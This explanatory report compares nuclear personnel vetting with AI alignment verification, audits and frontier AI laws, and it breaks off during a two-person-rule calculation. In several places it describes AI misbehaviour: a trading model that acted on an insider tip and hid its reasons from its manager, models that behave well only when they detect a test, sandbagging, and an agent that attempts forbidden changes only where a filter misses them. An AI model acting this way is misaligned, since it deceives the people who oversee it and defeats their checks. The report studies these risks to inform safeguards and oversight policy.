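# Comparing AI alignment verification with the vetting of people in high-stakes roles

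## What it means to vet a person and to verify an AI system

Vetting means checking a person's trustworthiness before and after an organisation gives them access or authority. Governments vet the people who handle nuclear weapons or read secret files, and medicine and the judiciary have their own ways of deciding who may operate on a patient or hear a case. Alignment verification is newer but has a similar purpose. Developers, regulators and outside researchers gather evidence, before and during use, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned well enough for a given role. Alignment here means the degree to which the system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Both vetting and verification aim to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim about safety or trustworthiness, based on evidence that others can check.

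The comparison now matters in practice because AI systems have access that only people used to have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists classified US military networks among the places where AI models run.

### An officer and an agent

The US Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sets the rules for vetting an officer for a post in nuclear command and control, the systems through which the government directs its nuclear weapons. A certifying official confirms the officer's security clearance, reads the personnel file and interviews the officer in person. Medical staff screen the officer's health records, and the officer must take a drug test. The criteria include technical proficiency, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward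 nuclear weapons duty". After the officer starts work, investigators repeat the background investigation every five years, and the officer must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that may affect reliability.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction, is given the same network access. Most US rules on insider risk would not clearly cover it because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, they refer to "a person" or "personnel".

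The Army's Cyber Command set up a task force in April 2026 to build AI agents for ordinary network defence, in jobs such as network analyst. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the procedure at a conference that October (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Staff train the agents and run them in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage. The agents then move gradually onto the Army's part of the Defense Department network, while human operators check their work, retrain them and loosen the restrictions step by step. Eubank said that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and that none had yet strayed.

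The officer and the agent both have to show that they can do the work, but the officer must also satisfy the certifying official on matters that performance at the console would not reveal, such as allegiance and health. Eubank described no equivalent inquiry for the agents, and it is not obvious what one would involve. Vetting a person normally begins with establishing who they are, and even this step has no settled counterpart for agents. Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that government agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Cossa also saw a conflict between the usual security principle of giving each user the least access the job requires and the tendency to give agents everything they need to work independently.

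### Competence and trustworthiness

The officer's criteria cover both technical competence and the qualities that affect how the officer will use it, namely allegiance and integrity. Neither guarantees the other, since a skilled engineer may sell secrets and a loyal one may misread a gauge.

AI researchers make the same distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) illustrates propensity with a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. On average these options pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A model that can calculate these averages may still take the certain 10 dollars every time. If its owner wanted the highest average return, the model fails because it is averse to risk, and better arithmetic would not help.

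Capability and propensity also need different measurements. On a standard capability test, the chance of success rises with ability. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each test item a lower and an upper limit, and a system should succeed when its propensity lies between them. Both limits are needed because a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a reactor operator is a hazard if they question every instruction or never question any.

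Instruments of this kind are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote the items, and another, without seeing the intended answers, judged which range of the propensity each item called for. Their ranges matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items and differed by at most one level at each end for 83.2 per cent. This comparison tested the items and did not measure how any particular AI system would score.

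Romero and colleagues prefer "propensity" because it is less loaded than "alignment". A propensity is a tendency, whereas alignment also depends on whether that tendency matches what the system's developers and users intended. Developers and users may intend different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) observes that a system that follows its developer's wishes closely may refuse a user's instruction. A claim that a system is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions the system matches.

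### Four dimensions of trustworthiness

In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, try to apply concepts from personnel security to AI. They define trust as the intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour, and trustworthiness as the extent to which the other has characteristics that would justify that trust. They use a model of trustworthiness with four dimensions: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A candidate can therefore be competent but lack the other three.

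Competence means being able to do what the role demands. The concept applies easily to AI, since developers already test their models on reading, reasoning and programming.

Integrity means behaving towards others by acceptable ethical standards. Honesty is a large part of it, and it comes in degrees. People lose some trust in a colleague who says false things in good faith, more in one who lies, and most in one who lies to manipulate them. Language models, the technology behind most current AI agents, can state falsehoods as confidently as facts, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Martin and Mercer add that a model that is nearly always right may pose its own danger, because its record of accuracy could lead people to accept one very damaging falsehood.

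Consistency means reliably doing what one has said one will do. This is easier to test in an AI system than in a person, because an evaluator can run the same test thousands of times and the system does not tire. It is harder to tell whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Some models may have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested. Such a model could behave well only when it detects a test, much as job applicants are on their best behavior in interviews.

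Of the qualities sought in vetting, benign intentions are the hardest to translate from people to AI systems. In a person, the phrase means wishing you or your organisation well. Martin and Mercer call the idea less clear-cut for AI, and their account of deliberate wrongdoing shows why. A human employee acts deliberately when they do something harmful that they know to be illicit. In a language model, "intent" might refer to the system's design, its written instructions, something those instructions imply without stating, or emergent behaviour that nobody asked for.

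Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader received an insider tip and traded on it, although it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading. The model then hid its reasons from its manager. In a human trader, this would be strong evidence of bad faith. They offer a more ordinary explanation, in which the model was pursuing its stated goal of making money and management's disapproval had no bearing on how it did so.

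They go on to argue that misleading answers from language models are no sign of deceitful intent, because the models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. That step is open to dispute, but an assessor does not have to settle it. Under a definition that follows the official US usage described by Pistillo and colleagues, an insider is a person or system with authorised access that can use it, deliberately or not, to cause harm. An assessor can therefore ask how a system tends to use its access without deciding whether it means well.

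Knowing a person's intentions helps predict what they will do in a new situation. Test results for an AI model cover only the situations tested, and extending them to new ones requires some theory of how the model works. Human intentions can't be observed directly either, but people who infer them from conduct can draw on more than a century of research on human behaviour. Martin and Mercer find no comparable body of knowledge about AI systems. However, they call the evidence on the origins of insider risk flimsy for both humans and AI, so the contrast should not be overstated.

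### Three kinds of measure

Organisations that must rely on people whose motives they cannot see use three kinds of measure, in proportions that vary from role to role.

Entry screening takes place before the organisation grants access, and includes record checks, interviews and tests. Few of its methods apply literally to a model, which has no debts, passport or former employers, though Martin and Mercer suggest loose equivalents such as its training data.

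Continuous evaluation includes monitoring, reporting by colleagues and retesting after the organisation has granted access. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned to harmful activity only after joining, so even a perfect entry check would have passed them. An AI system can also change after deployment. New data may shift its behaviour, well-meaning developers may gradually alter its instructions, or an attacker may insert their own.

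A structural safeguard is a rule that limits what any one actor can do, however trustworthy. Examples include the two-person rule for nuclear weapons and recusal, in which a judge withdraws from a case because they have a stake in it. Such rules do not depend on correct judgments of character. They can also make up for gaps in screening. For example, the Department of Defense allows some people to start nuclear duty on an interim certification, before their background investigation is complete, but forbids pairing two of them in a two-person team.

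The argument for structural safeguards is that other measures will sometimes fail. Breaking Defense reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, called human imperfection "a condition that we need to design for" and favoured layered defences and divided access to contain the damage from a single mistake. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concedes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from an AI company's own staff, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly recommends layers of protection for AI to avoid depending too much on any single measure.

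For AI, structural safeguards also matter because control does not depend only on alignment. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also control a misaligned one, which pursues objectives nobody intended. The measures needed depend on how capable the system is, and researchers disagree about whether any could control a highly capable one.

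### Mistakes in screening

Any screening method makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive flags someone harmless, and a false negative passes someone dangerous. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of the screened population that has the trait in question. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous, a test that catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the harmless applicants produces one false negative and 99 false positives, so most of the people it flags are harmless.

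The base rate is often unknown. Capable insiders hide what they do, and Martin and Mercer warn that organisations therefore underestimate how many there are. Applying a base rate to AI also requires care, because a thousand running copies of one model share the same training and may well share the same flaw, whereas a thousand applicants are different people. Screening the copies is therefore closer to making one decision than a thousand.

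The harm from each mistake also depends on the role. Wrongly barring an officer from nuclear duty can damage a career, and wrongly rejecting a model delays its developer and deprives its users of a useful tool. Passing someone who would misuse a nuclear weapon is far worse than either, so an organisation may accept many false positives to avoid one false negative.

### Two questions and five roles

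The differences between people and AI systems give reasons both for and against holding AI systems to a stricter standard. The law can punish a person, at least in theory, and fear of detection deters some would-be insider threats, but it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense. AI systems also tend to receive access to far more information than a human employee would. However, they undergo far more testing than any person would tolerate.

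The record of human vetting also helps show what is feasible. If no institution has ever achieved near-certainty about people's motives, that bears on whether to demand it for an AI system. Existing practice is not a proven model to copy, however, since much of personnel security rests on custom and, in Martin and Mercer's judgment, has only limited empirical support.

The human evidence comes from five roles: nuclear weapons crews, reactor operators, intelligence officers, judges and surgeons. People in these roles have authorised access or authority, can do severe harm with it, and have motives that others find hard to observe. Their safeguards mainly address different failures. Security clearances chiefly guard against betrayal. The checks on weapons crews and reactor operators also look for unreliability and instability. Recusal guards against bias, including bias in judges whose honesty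 nobody doubts, and surgical training and supervision guard mainly against incompetence. An AI system might fail in any of these ways, and a safeguard against one kind of failure may be useless against another. For example, years of supervised practice will expose an incompetent surgeon but may not expose a spy, who can do excellent work the whole time.

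## What AI developers are being asked to prove

A nuclear weapons officer cannot start work until a certifying official approves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on developers of the most capable AI models, but none gives an official comparable power over a model's release. These laws, the European Union's rules and several recent proposals between them call for proof of four things: that the developer has a safety procedure, that it ran tests, that an outsider checked its work, and that the system is safe. Most of the binding duties concern the procedure and the tests.

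### A procedure on paper

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

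These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

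The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, and the measures it takes when a model reaches them. The developer chooses both. It must follow what it has written, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. It may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An employer under a similar rule would have to publish its vetting policy and follow it, but could decide what the policy required.

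New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's briefing, says the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. The laws still differ in timing, penalties and outside checks.

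| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement by large developers | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
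| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York is still setting up enforcement of its RAISE Act. Spangler reported in September that the state's new AI oversight office had its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened its registration portal, which Chip Dispatch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use (*New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

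The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

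### Evidence that tests took place

The state laws also require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The laws do not prescribe particular tests or set a score that would bar a model from release.

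Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This fills a gap in the release reports, because a model can have extensive access inside its developer's company long before its release.

All three laws focus on capability. Propensity, what a model tends to do, enters mainly through two provisions. The first requires the framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company is using it internally. The second requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

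A developer could therefore collect considerable evidence that a model behaves badly without having an incident to report. There is a case for exempting tests, because a company that had to report every deception its own tests provoked might run fewer tests. The injury requirement is harder to defend if the aim is to learn how a model tends to behave. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Members of the nuclear reliability programme, by contrast, must report anything that may affect their own or a colleague's reliability, even if no one has been hurt.

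The EU Code addresses propensity more directly. Its safety chapter lists propensities among the sources of systemic risk that signatories should consider, including misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having goals modified. It still leaves developers to find a convincing way to measure them.

### A check by an outsider

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules against conflicts of interest. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses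 internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the framework was too lax to catch a dangerous model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

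*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and also judge its practices against outside standards. Because audits differ in how much confidence they justify, it defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

An **AAL-1** audit provides limited assurance and examines one AI system over a few weeks or months. Auditors send inputs to several versions of the model and read the outputs, including its written reasoning, but cannot inspect its internal workings. They can switch some safety filters on and off. They rely heavily on written statements from the company's staff for facts about the company. The audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, or glaring gaps between policies and documentation, but it offers no protection against intentional concealment.

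An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The audit can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditors.

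At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Continuous monitoring and detailed accounting of computing power should reveal most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. A sophisticated scheme that compromised the monitoring equipment could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes were very high.

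At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, auditors assume that a well-resourced company is looking for any chance to cheat. Verification is continuous, and several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted computing power. This level is modeled on arms control and could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Entirely new methods of evasion might still defeat it.

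Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they knew of early AAL-1 pilots and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 was possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if major investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

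An Illinois audit might resemble either AAL-1 or AAL-2. The law sets no minimum duration and does not specify what access auditors should have to the model itself, so a lot will depend on how auditors and companies interpret "reasonably necessary".

The levels mainly rank how well an audit resists deception by the company. Deception by the model is a separate problem, and Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. A flawless audit could establish that a developer ran every promised test on the right model and reported the results honestly, but those tests might still fail to show how the model will behave in use. In the nuclear programme, the equivalent would be an auditor checking the certifying official's work. The official could do everything properly and still misjudge the officer.

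### An argument that the system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires the developer to show that the system is safe, not just report finding no evidence of danger, since the developer may not have looked hard enough. The developer begins with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives the evidence for each. A good safety case also records the reasons for doubt.

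Suppose that a developer wants to let an AI agent maintain a company's computer network. Its main claim is that the agent, over 50,000 tasks, is very unlikely to make a forbidden change to the network. A skeleton of the argument, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts a forbidden change | One attempt per 10,000 tasks in a sandbox | The agent may behave better when it can tell that it is in a test |
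| A filter blocks such attempts | The filter stopped 99 of every 100 attempts in trials | The people running the trials may have missed ways around it |
| The agent in use is the one that the developer tested | Software signatures match, and staff log every update | New instructions could change its behaviour without changing the software |

At the tested rate, the agent would attempt about five forbidden changes in 50,000 tasks. If the filter misses 1 in 100 of these attempts, there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The customer can then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

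The multiplication is valid only if the filter is as likely to stop the agent's attempts in use as it was to stop those in the trials. An agent that worked out what the filter misses and attempted forbidden changes only in those cases would succeed all five times. The calculation therefore depends on an assumption about propensity that neither figure supports. Writing the argument out doesn't justify that assumption, but it helps a reviewer see that it needs checking.

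None of the three state laws requires a safety case. The EU Code comes closer, since signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a report justifying why each model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under the AAL scheme, auditors would start verifying most or all of a company's safety case at AAL-2 and would verify every material part at AAL-3.

### Company frameworks and proposed limits

The leading developers wrote their own frameworks before any state required one. For misalignment, these tend to promise evaluation and further safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It commits the company to reviewing a safety case before the external launch of any model that reaches a relevant capability level.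 The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories, which carried weaker commitments than risks such as biological weapons.

A company can also withdraw its promises. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and the organisers of a public statement against it cited that decision in November. The argument against unilateral pauses is that a company that stops alone leaves its competitors free to continue. If that is right, a credible commitment to pause needs the backing of several companies or a government.

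On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories jointly set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores indicate better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

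Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. Perplexity does not measure whether a model is aligned, so it could determine when a developer must prove safety but could not provide the proof.

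British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as the compact's subjects. The compact is still only a plan and places no duties on developers.

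### Too heavy or too weak

Critics who find the demands too heavy object that the duties are vague and that rules differ from state to state. A memorandum accompanying New York Governor Kathy Hochul's signing of the original RAISE Act in December 2025 criticised its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that later amendments brought the law closer to California's. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

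Supporters of the state laws reply that no such federal standard exists. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. The patchwork is also less severe than the objection suggests, because all three laws let developers meet incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule if the state designates one, although Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires audits. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. That figure leaves out staff time and the risk of exposing trade secrets, which may worry companies more than the fee.

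The opposite complaint is that companies still assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a move from disclosure towards independent verification. This answers part of the complaint, but the audits still let developers set their own thresholds.

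The penalties are also modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, which was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In Illinois, a large developer that skipped its first required audit would risk a fine no greater than the likely price of an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity and the higher fine for repeat violations could plausibly also deter a company that depends on public trust, but this is untested because the first audits are more than a year away.

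The definition of a frontier model is a less obvious weakness in the laws. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. If the states count operations in the same way, those models fall outside the definition, and the duties attached to it would not apply to them. Training methods have become more efficient, so the same amount of computing power now produces a more capable model than it did when California wrote its threshold. Legislators anticipated that the definition might become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update it, and New York's new office can make its own rules. Spangler reported that Hochul has suggested the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

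A legislature could now require developers to prove with a safety case that their systems are safe, but current methods may not be able to produce the evidence needed for the sub-claim about what the model tends to do. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and even at those levels, verification mainly covers what a company has done.

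## Nuclear weapons crews and the two-person rule

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program is meant to make failures by individual missile officers rare. A commander judges whether an officer is reliable enough for nuclear duty, but no one has to prove that the officer is safe. The separate two-person rule prevents even a reliable officer from launching a missile alone, so that a single failure does no harm. The rule works only if the two officers are unlikely to fail for the same reason, which is much harder to ensure with two copies of one AI model.

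### Certification

Department of Defense rules classify nuclear posts as "critical" or "controlled". Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical posts because they have both access to the weapons and the technical knowledge to misuse them. A crane operator who moves weapons has access without that knowledge, and so holds a controlled post. A critical post requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and a controlled post requires eligibility for a Secret clearance. Investigators must normally have finished the background investigation within the past five years.

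The clearance is only the first of several checks. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, reviews the personnel file and any local records of the candidate's conduct, and uses the interview to explain the duty to report problems. A medical officer decides which facts in the health records could affect reliability, and examines the candidate if the records are inadequate. Under Department of the Navy (2025) rules, candidates take the drug test within 120 days before their first certification, and military members repeat it at least once a year.

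The decision to certify someone rests on "an overall common sense judgment by the certifying official". The manual lists warning signs, such as unexplained wealth, a pattern of breaking rules or a poor attitude, and circumstances that might excuse them, such as a medical emergency that led to a debt. It doesn't weight these factors or set a passing score. An official who loses confidence in someone's reliability must remove them.

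A commander's judgement can take account of context that a test would miss, but it varies from one commander to another. For example, when someone moved into a nuclear post in the US Air Force, the commander of their old unit used to make the first assessment, often without any nuclear experience. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites Air Force officials who said these commanders often applied the standards too strictly or too loosely. The Air Force has since given the first review to a central office of specialists, although the new commander still makes the decision.

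### Reporting, removal and return

Certifying officials must observe their people often, but they also rely on the duty to report, which works only if colleagues are willing to speak up. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014), cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 per cent of cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, and the organisation had ignored it.

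Bunn and Sagan also describe the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Hasan had defended suicide bombing to peers and supervisors for years, yet every formal evaluation was positive. Removing an officer on security grounds took a long time, and Hasan's colleagues knew he would soon transfer and become someone else's responsibility. Nuclear units have stricter reporting rules than the Army applied to Hasan, but their members can face the same temptation to stay quiet.

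A certifying official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. Suspension takes the person off nuclear duty without opening a case for permanent removal, called decertification. In a decertification case, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official then has another 15 to announce a decision. If the reviewing official agrees, the decertification goes on the person's permanent record. Some findings, such as drug trafficking or the loss of a security clearance, make decertification mandatory.

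People can return if the reason for their removal no longer exists. The head of their service or agency must approve, and they then repeat the initial screening. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder must first complete treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a psychological evaluation. The Navy does not let members return if investigators find that they used illegal drugs.

### Size, cost and reform

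GAO counted 10,603 people in the programme at the end of 2016, including 5,919 in the Air Force and 3,880 in the Navy. Another 36,464 Air Force security personnel were in a separate programme with the same essential standards. The Air Force's April 2024 manual uses the name Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, according to Inside Defense.

Between 1975 and 1990 the services decertified roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent of certified personnel each year. They had all passed entry screening, so screening alone would have left them in their posts. The rate is a poor measure of how many were dangerous, because the grounds for removal range from drug use to medical problems. In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security personnel whom it had earlier removed or rejected, and found that 2,628 (83 per cent) could qualify again. Some had recovered from an illness or injury. Others may have been false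 positives, but the figures do not separate the two groups.

The Air Force spent nearly 38,000 work hours running the programme at its bases in 2012, when it covered more than 12,000 people, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program*. That is only about three hours per person, but airmen and an outside review criticised the administrative burden, and the Air Force rewrote its manual in early 2014. The new version dropped extra requirements that individual bases had added, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

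Inspections help explain why three hours a year caused so much resentment. Two wider reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014 found that inspectors went through hundreds of personnel and medical files, and sometimes cited a unit for filling in a form with the wrong colour ink. One person's mistake could earn a whole submarine or missile wing an unsatisfactory rating. Inspectors could also fault commanders for certifying someone improperly, even if that person had done the job without trouble. Some units responded by suspending people for every medical appointment off the base, accepting many false positives to avoid a single false negative that an inspector might find.

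The Department of Defense then reduced the standards to nine essential elements, including a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview and continuous monitoring. It also extended the time between inspections from 18 to 24 months and told inspectors to rely more on interviews and hypothetical scenarios than on files. Officials at one missile or bomber wing told GAO that people now felt more comfortable admitting mistakes. AI audits that reward complete paperwork could create the same problem by giving developers' staff a reason to hide small failures from the people best placed to learn from them.

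### The Malmstrom cheating scandal

One of the incidents behind the 2014 reviews involved officers whom the programme had certified. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly proficiency tests, some by texting each other the answers. It first named 34 officers, and by the end of the month it had identified 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers as having either cheated or known about the cheating and said nothing. In March it removed nine commanders at the base. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed that their careers depended on scoring 100.

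The Air Force had about 500 launch officers at three bases, so the 92 made up about 18 per cent of the force, but about 48 per cent of the launch officers at Malmstrom. This clustering matters because both members of a launch crew come from the same base and are exposed to the same pressures. The 92 had broken the rules together, although each had a duty to report the others. Cheating on a test is far less serious than misusing a weapon, and nothing in the scandal suggests that these officers would have misused one.

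### How a Minuteman crew launches

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for any task that could give access to a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule applies to the crews of Minuteman missiles, the land-based missiles that Malmstrom operates.

1. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, share a shift in an underground launch centre that controls ten missiles.
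2. A launch order arrives as a coded message. Each officer decodes it separately, and they compare the results.
3. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one of them.
4. They take sealed codes from the safe and check them against the message to confirm that the order is genuine.
5. They enter an unlocking code that came with the order. The crew does not have this code beforehand.
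6. Both officers operate their launch controls at the same moment. The controls are too far apart for one person to work them all.
7. Normally, a second crew in another launch centre must do the same before any missile leaves. Other crews in the squadron can also intervene to block an unauthorised launch.

The two-person rule provides protection because each officer can stop the process. Assigning two people to a job is not enough if one of them can do it alone. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner.

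### The value of a second person

Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to take part in an unauthorised launch during some period. If one officer's willingness is independent of the other's, the chance that both are willing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, which is a thousand times lower than the chance for a single officer.

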